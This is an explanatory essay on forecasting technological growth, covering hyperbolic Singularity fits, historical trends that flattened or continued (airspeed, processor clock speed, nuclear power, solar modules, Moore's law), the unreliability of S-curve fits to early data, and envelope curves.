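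Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same explanation for why world output accelerated greatly over ten thousand years, yet output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. Output accelerated while more output led to more people, and growth became steady after that link weakened.

If this is right, the acceleration stopped in 1960 because one link in the loop failed, and a substitute for that link could restart it. Alexander suggests that AI might be that substitute, if money could buy machines that do research. That depends on what AI can do, which can't be determined by fitting curves to ancient population figures.

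### Dates that depend on the search

The precision of these forecasts is also misleading. Von Foerster got his margin of 5.5 years by assuming that one hyperbola fitted the whole record. But a larger exponent can partly offset a later date of infinity, so different dates can fit similar data. Yakovenko describes a study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who used population data up to 2000 and fitted curves that reach infinity in 2030, 2040 and 2050. The exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, and all three curves fitted decently. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* reports a reasonably good fit even with an infinity around 2100.

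A deliberately absurd essay, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), takes this problem to its extreme. Its author fitted hyperbolas with a shared date of infinity to five measures of AI progress:

- scores on MMLU, a test for language models
- the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model
- the time between major model releases
- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot
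- the number of research papers about "emergent" behavior in AI

When the author searched for the Singularity date that best fitted all five together, the result was always the latest date the search allowed, so a search ending in 2100 would give 2100.

This happens because a hyperbola is almost straight long before it reaches infinity. If a curve reaches infinity in a thousand years, its slope changes by only 1% over a five-year record. A hyperbola therefore fits roughly straight data better the later it reaches infinity, so the fitted date is the latest one the search allows.

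Of the five series, only the count of papers about emergence had its own best-fitting date for the infinity, a Tuesday in 2034. The acceleration was therefore in researchers' interest in the subject. Without that series, the date jumped back to the edge of the search range. A reader later noticed that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, but rerunning the fit with corrected scores gave the same date to the millisecond, because the test scores had never affected it.

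## Which technology trends flattened, and which continued?

Most technology forecasts extend an ordinary exponential trend rather than a curve that runs to infinity. Some of these trends flattened within a few decades, and others continued for longer than many experts expected.

| Measure | Period of fast change | Rate | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official airspeed record | 1906–1965 | Doubled every 9 years | Rose 6% by 1976, then stopped |
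| Clock speed of PC processors | 1993–2004 | Doubled every 2 years | Only about 60% higher after 20 years |
| World nuclear capacity | 1960 to the late 1970s | Doubled about every 3 years | Only about a fifth higher in 2025 than in 1990 |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | 2007–2012 | Halved every 5 months | By 2022, halving took more than 5 years |
| Price of solar modules | 1956–2013 | Halved every 5 years | Fell even faster up to 2024 |
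| Cost of lighting in the UK | 1800–2000 | Halved every 17 years | LEDs have reduced it further |
| Transistors per microprocessor | 1971–2021 | Doubled every 2 years | Still rising, but cost per transistor has fallen less |

Cases like these can show why trends flatten, but not how often, because anyone can choose examples that suit a conclusion. In *When will the technological singularity occur?* (2013), the physicist Christopher Baird argues that it never will. His evidence includes the airspeed record, which had stood for 37 years, and the height of the tallest building, which had grown roughly linearly. He also cites US patents per million people, which fell from 350 a year around 1915 to 250 in 1995, and concludes that just about any indicator of technology is either linear or stagnating. But solar modules had been getting about 10% cheaper every year since 1980, and a writer who picked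 them, lighting and transistors could argue the opposite. To estimate how often trends flatten, we would need a set of trends that somebody chose without knowing how they turned out.

### Aircraft speed

The official airspeed record rose from 26 mph in 1906 to 2,070 mph in 1965. Piston-engined aircraft set the early records and had almost reached their limit by 1939, when a German Messerschmitt flew at 469 mph. The fastest piston-engined aircraft in level flight today is only about 13% faster. Jets took the record past 600 mph in 1945 and past 2,000 mph in 1965.

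On 28 July 1976, Eldon Joersz and George Morgan of the US Air Force set a speed record of 2,193 mph in a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird spy plane. Joersz recalls in Woolen's *Mission Possible* that the crew hardly thought about how long the record would stand. It has lasted fifty years. If the record had kept doubling about every nine years after 1965, it would now be around 200,000 mph, about eight times the speed a spacecraft needs to escape Earth's gravity.

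Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay about people who expect trends to flatten too soon, attributes the halt to two causes: the last generation of jet engines reached its limit at about 2,200 mph, and nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a successor. The engine limit seems the weaker explanation, because other types of engine have powered faster flights. An uncrewed American test vehicle with a ramjet, a jet engine without a rotating compressor, reached 2,881 mph in the 1950s. The rocket-powered X-15 carried a pilot at 4,519 mph in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA aircraft with a more advanced jet engine reached 6,755 mph in 2004.

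So faster flight was possible but expensive, partly because air severely heats an aircraft at such speeds. Few customers needed it, and missiles and satellites could do much of the work that air forces had wanted extreme speed for. Even the SR-71's pilots had little interest in the record. According to Code One Magazine's *Absolute Blackbirds*, several flew faster than 2,193 mph on other flights without attempting an official record.

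The top speed of passenger air travel has fallen. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, began service in 1976 at about 1,350 mph, and its two airlines retired it in 2003. Airliners now cruise at 550 to 600 mph, much as they did in the late 1950s. One reason is that the US has banned civil supersonic flight over land since 1973 to protect people from sonic booms, the loud shock waves that supersonic aircraft produce. The ban largely confined Concorde to ocean routes. Concorde also burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and only 14 entered airline service.

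The ban may soon end. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*, reports that the Federal Aviation Administration proposed in June 2026 to replace it with a limit on the pressure of the boom. The agency planned to develop further standards, including for noise at takeoff and landing, by mid-2027. These changes could bring back supersonic passenger flights, but they wouldn't restart exponential growth in speed. The airliner that the American company Boom Supersonic is designing would be slower than Concorde.

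### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock sets how fast it works through instructions. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, ran at up to 740,000 cycles per second (740 kHz), according to *CPU DB*, a database of processor history. Clock speeds grew fastest later on. Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006* lists 60 MHz for Intel's 1993 Pentium and 3,800 MHz for its 2005 successor, which works out to a doubling every two years.

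Clock speeds then nearly stopped rising. Intel introduced a 3.8 GHz chip in late 2004. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade At The Ceiling* (2014), the company took another ten years to announce a PC chip with a base speed of 4 GHz. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz only in short bursts.

The cause was the end of Dennard scaling, a set of rules that the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues published in 1974. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains how it worked. Suppose engineers make a transistor 1.4 times smaller in every dimension and also lower its voltage by a factor of 1.4:

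- Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip.
- Each transistor switches 1.4 times faster, so the clock can run 1.4 times faster.
- The energy per switch depends on the size of the circuit and the square of the voltage, so it falls by a factor of 1.4 × 1.4², or about 2.7.

A chip with twice as many transistors as its predecessor needs the same power if each transistor switches 1.4 times as often and uses 2.7 times less energy per switch. Each generation of chips could therefore be faster and more complex without getting hotter.

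Chip voltages almost stopped falling in the early 2000s because of leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. Leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that engineers take off a transistor's threshold, the voltage at which it turns on. Thresholds started at around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible, so engineers could lower them for years without much harm, but leakage eventually became a noticeable share of a chip's power. At a constant voltage, the energy per switch falls by a factor of only 1.4 per generation, so a chip with twice the transistors and a 1.4 times faster clock needs twice the power. The fastest chips already used close to 130 watts, roughly the most that air cooling can handle.

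This limit exists because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the transistor's barrier. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues note in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that Dennard had already identified the problem in 1974. The physics known then was enough to predict that clock speeds would run into trouble, but not to predict when.

The exponential trend in clock speed had also depended partly on a design technique that was almost exhausted by 2003–2004. Horowitz and colleagues found that clock speeds doubled with each generation of chips, although transistors became only about 1.4 times faster. Designers got the rest largely by dividing the work into shorter steps. One clock cycle lasted as long as 60 to 90 basic switching delays at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. Shortening the steps further would have brought little benefit and used even more power.

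The industry's own forecasters missed the change. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), a joint plan by the world's chipmakers, projected that clock speed would rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. The 2016 figure was about seven times too high, even though the forecasters had allowed for a slowdown. Slides by the computer scientist Andrew Kahng (2002) show that clock speed had historically doubled every two years, and that the roadmap assumed a doubling every three years until 2010 and every five years after that. At the historical rate, clock speed would have reached about 300 GHz in 2016.

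The same roadmap was much more accurate about transistor counts. It predicted that high-performance processors would have 2.2 billion transistors in 2010 and 8.8 billion in 2016. Intel's large server chips had about 2.3 billion and 7.2 billion in those years.

Kurzweil's 2005 book also used their clock-speed forecasts in its case for a Singularity. The source note for its clock-speed chart, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, lists past data for 1976 to 1999 and roadmap forecasts for 2001 to 2016. Most of the growth in those forecasts never happened.

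Chips kept improving, however. Designers began putting several processors, called cores, on each chip and running each core at a moderate speed that used less energy per instruction. Semiconductor Engineering compares Intel's 3.8 GHz chip of 2004, which had about 125 million transistors and a power rating of 115 watts, with its 4 GHz chip of 2014. The later chip had four cores, 1.4 billion transistors and a power rating of 88 watts.

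The National Research Council found that the speed of a single processor on standard tests grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004, and much more slowly afterwards. Extra cores help only if programmers can divide a task into parts that run at the same time. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results from a later version of those tests, covering 2017 to 2024. Performance kept rising, but the fitted trend is linear rather than exponential.

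### Nuclear power

World nuclear capacity grew from less than one gigawatt in 1960 to about 100 gigawatts in the late 1970s. Official forecasters expected this growth to continue. In the early 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency projected between 3,600 and 5,000 gigawatts by 2000, and the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 reactors in the United States. In 2000, the world had about 350 gigawatts and the United States had 104 reactors, roughly a tenth of what the agencies had forecast.

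Nuclear power also became more expensive in the US. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the cost of electricity from new US plants varied widely but generally doubled or tripled. For several decades, experts' forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. By comparison, the price of coal after inflation had no long-term trend in 150 years, and solar modules became far cheaper.

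Each plant was a huge construction project, and many had their own design, so builders had little chance to learn by repetition. Regulators tightened safety rules while plants were under construction, which forced builders to redo work, and high interest rates made every delay more expensive. Electricity use also grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities no longer needed all the plants they had planned.

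The decline in American reactor orders began before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which often gets the blame. American utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident and the stricter rules that followed made a recovery harder. France built most of its reactors in about 15 years and still gets most of its electricity from them, so the American decline was not due to a physical limit.

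### DNA sequencing

Trends can speed up as well as flatten, and the fall in the cost of sequencing DNA sped up. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked its sequencing centers' cost of reading one human genome, which fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $7 million in late 2007, halving about every 20 months. New machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once then replaced the older method, and by the start of 2012 a genome cost less than $8,000.

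Forecasters call a lasting change in a trend's rate a structural break. The cost of sequencing a human genome had one around 2008, when it began falling much faster. The decline later slowed, and the cost was still about $500 in 2022, down from about $1,200 in late 2015. If the cost had kept falling as it did between 2007 and 2012, sequencing a genome in 2022 would have cost a twentieth of a cent.

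The decline has slowed but not ended, and sequencing companies have since advertised genomes for $100 or less. Those prices usually leave out labor and the cost of the machine, so they aren't comparable with the institute's figures. The decline probably slowed partly because the new method had matured, and partly because one company, Illumina, sold most of the machines and faced little pressure to cut prices.

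### Solar modules

Farmer and Lafond put the price of solar modules in 1956 at $256 per watt of capacity, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it had fallen by a factor of 2,330, to $0.82. They used the record of many technologies to calculate about a 5% chance that the price would be as high in 2030 as in 2013.

If the price had fallen 10% a year, it would have reached about $0.26 by 2024, but standard Chinese modules sold for around $0.10 wholesale that year. Part of the difference may be temporary, because Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling at a loss. The module is only one part of a solar installation, and Farmer and Lafond note that the other parts had not become cheaper as quickly.

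Yearly solar installations kept growing even though the International Energy Agency repeatedly projected that they would level off. Astral Codex Ten describes a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra that shows this by comparing actual installations with the projections in successive editions of the agency's main annual report, the *World Energy Outlook*. The world added about 17 gigawatts of solar power in 2010 and about 600 in 2024, doubling every 2.7 years on average.

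The agency points out that its scenarios show the effects of particular policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair defense of any single edition, since governments did introduce new subsidies, but it is less convincing as an explanation for years of errors in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example from outside technology, in which the United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates were about to level off. The essay accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that this is no reason to expect one to flatten just when we make the forecast.

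### Lighting

Lighting has one of the longest records of any technology. The economists Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that by 2000, a given amount of light in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth of its price in 1800, and the average person used about 6,500 times as much light. Over those two centuries, people moved from candles and oil lamps to gas and then to electricity.

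This is slow by the standards of electronics. At the same rate, light becomes only about 20 times cheaper over a 75-year lifetime.

One part of the trend, the energy efficiency of lamps, is also approaching a physical limit. A traditional light bulb produces about 15 lumens, the unit of visible light, for each watt of electricity. Good LED lamps produce 100 to 200. Even a perfect lamp could produce only about 300 to 400 lumens of white light per watt, because a watt of electricity can produce at most a watt of light and the eye has a fixed sensitivity to each color. So the efficiency of the best lamps can double only about once more. After that, light could get cheaper only through cheaper lamps or electricity.

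### How far Moore's law still holds

Experts have been warning about the end of Moore's law for decades. The industry's 1999 roadmap included a "Red Brick Wall" that could block further shrinking of transistors by 2005. Kahng explains that a red brick was a technical requirement with no known solution. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* quotes the 2001 edition, in which the forecasters moved the possible date from 2005 to 2003.

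Articles from 2000 about the wall focused on leakage through the gate oxide, an insulating layer that was thinning to only a few atoms. Leakage was a real danger, but in 2007 Intel switched to a different insulating material that could be thicker, and transistor counts continued to grow. Engineers did have "no known solution" in 1999, but they had several years to find one.

Whether Moore's law still holds today depends on what we measure.

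The number of transistors in a product is still growing rapidly. Nvidia's leading AI processor had 80 billion in 2022, and its successor had 208 billion in 2024. But the successor is two chips joined together, each with 104 billion transistors, so the count per chip rose by only 30%. Chipmakers can't keep making each chip bigger, because the machines that print the circuits can expose only a limited area at once. The limit was about 800 square millimeters in the 2001 roadmap, and it is not much larger now.

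Density, the number of transistors in a given area, is growing more slowly. It used to double with each generation of chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of its "2-nanometer" chips in late 2025, and by the company's figures, the new process fits about 15% more transistors into a typical chip than the previous one.

Transistor cost has departed furthest from the old trend. Moore's 1965 article was largely about cost, since it described how many components a chip should have to make each one as cheap as possible. According to TechInsights' *History of the Microprocessor, Part 3*, improvements in transistor cost had begun to fall short of his prediction by 2012. In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive declared Moore's law dead, and within days Intel's chief executive insisted that it was alive. Both had a point, because Nvidia's chief executive was talking mainly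 about cost and Intel's about how many transistors the company could fit into one package.

Computing power per dollar, on which Kurzweil's argument mostly depends, kept growing after Dennard scaling ended. Designers achieved this partly by building chips for particular kinds of work, such as the many simple calculations that AI systems can do in parallel. The growth rate is less certain. The research group Epoch AI found a doubling time of about two and a half years for graphics processors between 2006 and 2021, compared with the 16 months that Kurzweil's figures imply. Over 75 years, these two rates would give results that differ by a factor of tens of millions. The industry has also needed many more researchers to keep up the pace.

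### Why trends flatten

The trends that flattened did so for several kinds of reason, usually in combination.

Physical limits are the easiest to anticipate, because engineers can sometimes calculate them decades ahead. But a limit applies to a particular design. Piston engines had nearly reached theirs by 1939, yet aircraft with other engines later flew more than four times faster. Even a correct calculation may be little help in predicting when a trend will flatten. Clock speeds kept rising for thirty years after Dennard's paper.

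Weak demand is harder to see in a chart, which shows what engineers achieved, not what the next improvement would cost or who would pay for it. Nine years before the SR-71 set its speed record, the X-15 had flown twice as fast. Demand can also keep a trend going. Cheaper solar modules attracted more buyers, whose orders paid for larger factories, and prices fell further. In American nuclear power, however, rising costs discouraged orders that might have helped builders learn.

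Regulation and safety matter most for technologies that can harm or disturb people who don't use them, such as reactors and supersonic aircraft. Governments pay much less attention to the number of transistors on a chip. Rules can change, unlike laws of physics, but the American ban on supersonic flight has lasted for more than fifty years.

Finally, engineers may start improving a different measure, as they did when they added cores instead of raising clock speeds. The old curve then flattens even though the technology is still improving. A forecaster who tracks only the old measure may wrongly conclude that progress has stopped, but one who always switches to whichever measure is still growing will never find that a trend has ended. A better test is whether improving the new measure brings the same benefits as improving the old one. Extra cores speed up drawing a picture, since each can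 work on a different part, but not a calculation in which every step depends on the one before.

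## Why can early data not show when growth will slow?

Chip designers could not predict from physics when clock speeds would stop rising. Forecasters can also try to predict a slowdown by fitting an S-curve to the data so far and reading off its midpoint and ceiling, but this rarely works before growth has visibly slowed. Tsai and colleagues found that the method remains popular.

### The size of the early bend

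The logistic curve comes from a single equation:

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the quantity, y′ is how fast it grows, k is its early growth rate, and L is the ceiling. The fraction of the ceiling reached is f = y/L. Dividing the equation by L gives f′ = kf(1 − f).

To solve it, we can follow the ratio of the growth already achieved to the growth still to come, R = f/(1 − f):

R′ = f′/(1 − f)² = kf/(1 − f) = kR

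So R grows exponentially from beginning to end, even while y is leveling off. At the midpoint, M, half the growth has happened and R is 1, which means that R = e^(k(t − M)). Since f = R/(1 + R), the quantity itself is:

y = LR/(1 + R) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − M)))

Long before the midpoint, R is tiny and 1 + R is almost 1, so y is almost LR, which is a pure exponential. Extending that exponential gives LR/(Lf) = 1/(1 − f) times the true value.

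The table shows what this means for a quantity that at first doubles every two years.

| Fraction of the ceiling reached | The exponential is too high by | Growth left before the ceiling | Time until the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 10,000-fold | 26.6 years |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 19.9 years |
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold | 13.3 years |
| 10% | 11% | 10-fold | 6.3 years |
| 25% | 33% | 4-fold | 3.2 years |
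| 50% | 100% | 2-fold | None |

R is the present level divided by the distance left to the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, R is 1/99. If R doubles every two years, it needs about 6.6 doublings, or 13.3 years, to reach 1, the midpoint of the curve. If the ceiling is 10,000 times the present level instead of 100 times, the midpoint takes about twice as long to reach, but the data so far differ by only about 1%.

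Few measurements of technology are that precise. If each has a typical error of 10%, the departure from exponential growth is smaller than the error until the quantity reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, which happens roughly six years before the midpoint.

In practice the bend stays hidden for longer, because a forecaster has to estimate the early exponential from the same data, and the best-fitting exponential also fits part of the bend. Suppose we have 20 years of yearly measurements with independent errors of 10%. At a tenth of the ceiling, the bend left after fitting an exponential is about 0.8 standard errors, far too little to notice. It reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical evidence, at about a quarter of the ceiling, only three years before the midpoint.

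### What early data measure

Better measurements would help if we knew that the curve was logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that without this knowledge even perfect measurements may not be enough. They write the equation for S-curves in a more general form:

y′ = k × H(y) × y

H is the damping term, which starts at 1 and falls to zero as y reaches the ceiling, L. On a logistic curve, H is 1 − y/L. Early data are informative about k, because growth is still almost unrestrained, but not very informative about H, which has barely begun to fall.

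In one of the paper's examples, H stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then falls linearly to zero. Growth is perfectly exponential up to that midpoint and starts to slow immediately afterwards. Sandberg and colleagues plot four such curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Any two of them are identical until the one with the lower ceiling reaches its midpoint. Before then, even infinitely many error-free measurements could not distinguish them. Statisticians call a quantity like this ceiling unidentifiable, because different values of it lead to the same data.

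Three error-free measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve, but that precision comes from assuming a particular damping term. If the real process has a different one, fitting a logistic curve gives what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty".

Damping can change partway through for ordinary reasons. The first people to buy a new product are often enthusiasts. If everyone else has different needs and learns about products differently, early sales don't show how many people will eventually buy it.

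The paper makes the same point with two simulated epidemics. In both, 10% of people belong to one group and 90% to another. In one epidemic, most of the larger group is immune. In the other, its members take ten days to become infectious. The total number of cases is the same in both epidemics for 18 days, then diverges sharply. Anyone forecasting from the case numbers on day 18 should have made the same forecast for both.

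Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis of an S-curve model in which early data determined the growth rate well but the ceiling poorly, while data from after the midpoint did the opposite. We therefore learn the ceiling mainly after the slowdown we wanted to predict has begun.

### Why fitted midpoints fall near the present

Errors in fits to early data tend to go in one direction, so they are unlikely to average out. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which individuals infect one another, and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the cases so far. Until the epidemic reached its real midpoint, at around the 20th time step, the fitted midpoint moved forward with the date of the forecast and stayed close to it. A forecaster using these fits would have repeatedly predicted that growth was about to slow.

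Early estimates of a logistic curve's ceiling tend towards twice the present level, which would put the curve's midpoint at the present. This happens because a distant ceiling has almost no effect on the curve so far. If the last few measurements happen to be low, only a nearby ceiling can match them. If they happen to be high, a logistic curve matches them no better than an exponential, and the fitted ceiling may be enormous.

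Forecasters have found the same bias in real data. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) estimates that he fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves over 22 years. He warns that fitted curves flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. To compensate, he tries several fits that weight the data points differently and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) report that studies modeling the spread of new products often estimated a final number of buyers close to the number who had already bought the product.

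Modis's own fit to US economic output may be an example. In his 2012 chapter against the Singularity, Modis reports that a logistic curve matched the data three times better than an exponential by a standard measure of fit. He concluded that output had almost reached the curve's midpoint and that growth would progressively slow from 2013. If the midpoint had been in 2013, output would have risen by the same amount in the ten years after that date as in the ten years before. But it rose by considerably more in the later decade. An S-curve fitted to any trend that is still growing quickly, including the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, could misplace the midpoint in the same way.

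### Peak oil

Forecasts of "peak oil" show that the bias can last for decades, even when forecasters have plenty of data and good reason to expect a limit. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, so the total extracted should follow some kind of S-curve. Annual production is the slope of that curve, so it should peak at the midpoint and then decline.

In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert used this reasoning to predict that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. US production did peak in 1970. World production kept growing, and later forecasters kept predicting that its peak was close. Sandberg and colleagues plot many of these predictions by the year of the forecast. As the expected dates passed, new forecasts put the peak a little further ahead. Some of the forecasters hadn't fitted S-curves, so the curve-fitting bias can't explain every error.

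Even Hubbert's forecast was only partly right. US production fell for most of the four decades after its 1970 peak, but drillers then learned to extract oil from shale, and by 2018 production had passed that peak. An S-curve that accurately describes the use of one method may not account for the effect of the next.

### How much of the curve a fit needs

Fitting an S-curve becomes more useful once much of the curve is complete. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Debecker and Modis measured how much data it takes by fitting about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data, varying the size of the random errors and how much of the curve the data covered, and which part. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.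 Modis's 2007 article gives the confidence as 95%.

Some of Modis's forecasts did well at about this stage. His chapter describes a curve he fitted to the share of US deaths caused by AIDS, using data up to 1988. The curve leveled off at 2.3% in the late 1990s, although many people feared that the disease would keep spreading exponentially. The share did level off near 2.3%, before better treatments reduced it. But AIDS already caused about 1% of US deaths in 1988, so the curve was close to its midpoint when he fitted it.

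The uncertainty is much larger when the data cover less of the curve. Modis also fitted a logistic curve to world population from the time of Christ to 2000. Its ceiling was 1.75 trillion people, almost 300 times the population in 2000. He gives an uncertainty of up to 75% either way, with 90% confidence, so the range is about 440 billion to 3.1 trillion. But another logistic curve in the same chapter, fitted to data from 1900 to 2009, stays below 10 billion throughout this century.

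The second curve is far outside the range of the first. Error estimates like these allow for noisy data, but not for the chance that a single logistic curve doesn't describe the whole process, which is often the larger risk. Modis acknowledges that later data have invalidated some excellent fits. He argues that a logistic forecast holds only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period the data cover. This condition is reasonable but hard to check in advance, and a forecaster could use it afterwards to excuse almost any failure.

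Researchers still disagree about whether to trust a ceiling estimated before the midpoint. In a section of Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, Modis notes that some researchers reject all such estimates, and replies that the simulations at least quantify the uncertainty.

Knowing the growth rate in advance helps in estimating the ceiling. In another test, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last of them at 27% of the ceiling. Over 500 trials, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they already knew it. Individual estimates were much less accurate than these averages. The test was also easier than most real forecasts, because the researchers considered only ceilings between 0 and 2. A technology forecaster may not know whether the ceiling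 is twice the present level or a million times higher.

### Choosing between S-curves

The forecaster also has to choose which kind of S-curve to fit. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, listed 29 models from the literature and divided them into three classes according to when growth stops accelerating. They tested the models on simulated data, where they knew which process had produced each set of numbers. They found it easier to identify a class of plausible models than to pick the best one. Sandberg and colleagues quote them as saying that measures of how well a model fits past data "alone give inadequate guidance" for choosing one.

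The choice can matter a good deal. On the Gompertz curve, a common alternative to the logistic, the growth rate falls in proportion to the logarithm of the growth still to come:

y′ = b × ln(L/y) × y

A Gompertz curve grows fastest at 37% of its ceiling, whereas a logistic curve does so at 50%. If a product's yearly sales peak when the total sold reaches 100 million, a logistic curve implies a final total of 200 million, and a Gompertz curve implies 272 million. The forecasts differ by more than a third even though the forecaster already knows when sales peaked.

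Meade and Islam found that combining the forecasts of several models tended to work better than using a single one. In a later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), they added that simpler models tend to forecast better than complex ones, and that a model's short-term forecasts are a good indication of whether it suits the data. These are sensible ways to reduce errors, but if none of the data show a slowdown yet, every model in the combination lacks the same information.

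### Modis's tenfold argument

Modis uses the logistic curve to argue that a Singularity is impossible. He starts from the "knee" of an exponential, the point where growth seems to take off. He acknowledges that an exponential has no such point, so he redefines the knee as the moment when an S-curve departs noticeably from the matching exponential. He suggests a gap of 15%, which occurs when the quantity reaches 13% of its ceiling. From there it can grow only seven- or eightfold, so he concludes that the remaining growth is about one order of magnitude, or tenfold.

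This follows if the curve is logistic and we have already seen it bend. Other curves can bend just as visibly with far more growth to come. Suppose a quantity on a Gompertz curve starts at one part in 485 million of its ceiling. By the time it has grown about sevenfold, an exponential fitted to its initial growth is 11% too high, yet the quantity can still grow by a factor of 66 million. A logistic curve has the same gap at a tenth of its ceiling, when it can grow only tenfold more.

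The argument fails for a trend that has not slowed, since the slowdown would be the evidence that the ceiling is near. Modis tries to cover this case by also claiming that a process below 10% of its final level can't seriously affect society. He compares such a process to a tree seedling that a rabbit might eat. Computer chips are a counterexample. Intel's 1993 Pentium had about 3 million transistors, less than 0.01% of the average microprocessor's count in 2021, yet personal computers had already changed office work by 1993.

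Some of the forecasts in his chapter have also failed:

- **Transistors per chip.** Modis expected growth of at most about eightfold from the level of the early 2010s. By 2021, the average microprocessor had about 25 times as many transistors as Intel's large server chips of 2010.
- **Internet users.** He expected the share of people online outside the US and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. He allowed for another wave of growth later, but only after about a decade of little change. By 2022, well over half of these people were online.

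In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil argues from physics instead of curve fitting. He says that, given the matter and energy computation needs, computing power per dollar could still improve by a factor of trillions. A trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings, which would take 80 years at one doubling every two years. But engineers may stop well short of a physical limit, as aircraft designers did, so Kurzweil's estimate doesn't give a date for the slowdown either.

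### Every exponential ends

The best remedy is still to know the ceiling from something other than the growth data. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and physics limits how much light a lamp can produce from a watt of electricity. A forecaster who knows such a limit can see how much of the growth has already happened.

Every exponential ends, but without such knowledge, this fact doesn't help much in predicting when. It was as true of transistor counts in 1975 as in 2021, and they doubled 23 times in between. Someone who used it in 1975 to predict an imminent slowdown would have been wrong for more than four decades.

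A good exponential fit is poor evidence that the slowdown is far away. A quantity that doubles every two years could fit an exponential well over 20 years of yearly data with 10% errors, yet be three years from the midpoint of a logistic curve. If damping begins suddenly, as in Sandberg and colleagues' example, the fit could be perfect the day before growth starts to slow.

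## Can new technologies keep the overall trend exponential?

Kurzweil accepts that progress in each computing technology eventually levels off, but he expects a new one to replace it. His exponential trend therefore depends on every replacement arriving in time.

### Envelope curves

Forecasters already relied on this idea in the 1960s, when they extended envelope curves into the future. An envelope curve is the overall trend formed by the best available technology at each date. The physicist and economist Robert Ayres was one of the method's defenders. Hetman, in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for a NATO aerospace group, explains that the forecaster plots the performance of each successive technology over time, then draws a smooth curve that touches them all. A forecaster who extends that curve predicts that something better will arrive, without having to know what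 it will be.

The method assumes that technological progress has a kind of inertia. Hetman noted that envelopes often looked straight on a logarithmic scale, but he expected them to bend into S-curves eventually. He also complained that forecasters had been using the same examples for a decade. One of his charts showed top speeds through the year 2000. Its envelope ran from trains through aircraft and chemical rockets to nuclear rockets and an interstellar spacecraft, but no nuclear rocket had flown by 2000.

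Kurzweil's chart of computing power per dollar is also an envelope curve. However, chips have been the leading technology since the late 1960s, longer than vacuum tubes and separate transistors combined. Most of the modern record therefore shows how far engineers could improve one technology, and provides little evidence about how reliably a new one arrives.

### When a successor is late

Suppose technologies A, B and C have ceilings of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. Each follows a logistic curve on which the ratio of growth achieved to growth remaining rises 20-fold every decade. If they arrive on schedule, they reach their midpoints in years 0, 20 and 40. The table also shows what happens if C is 20 years late.

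| Year | A | B | C, on time | C, late | Best if C is on time | Best if C is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 6 | Below 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 95 | 480 | 125 | Below 1 | 480 | 480 |
| 20 | 100 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 6 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 30 | 100 | 9,500 | 48,000 | 125 | 48,000 | 9,500 |
| 40 | 100 | 9,980 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 500,000 | 9,980 |

If C is on time, the best available technology improves about tenfold every decade, almost a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If C is late, it improves by only 5% between year 30 and year 45, when C overtakes B. Growth then returns to its old pace, but the trend remains 20 years behind, a factor of 100 below the original line.

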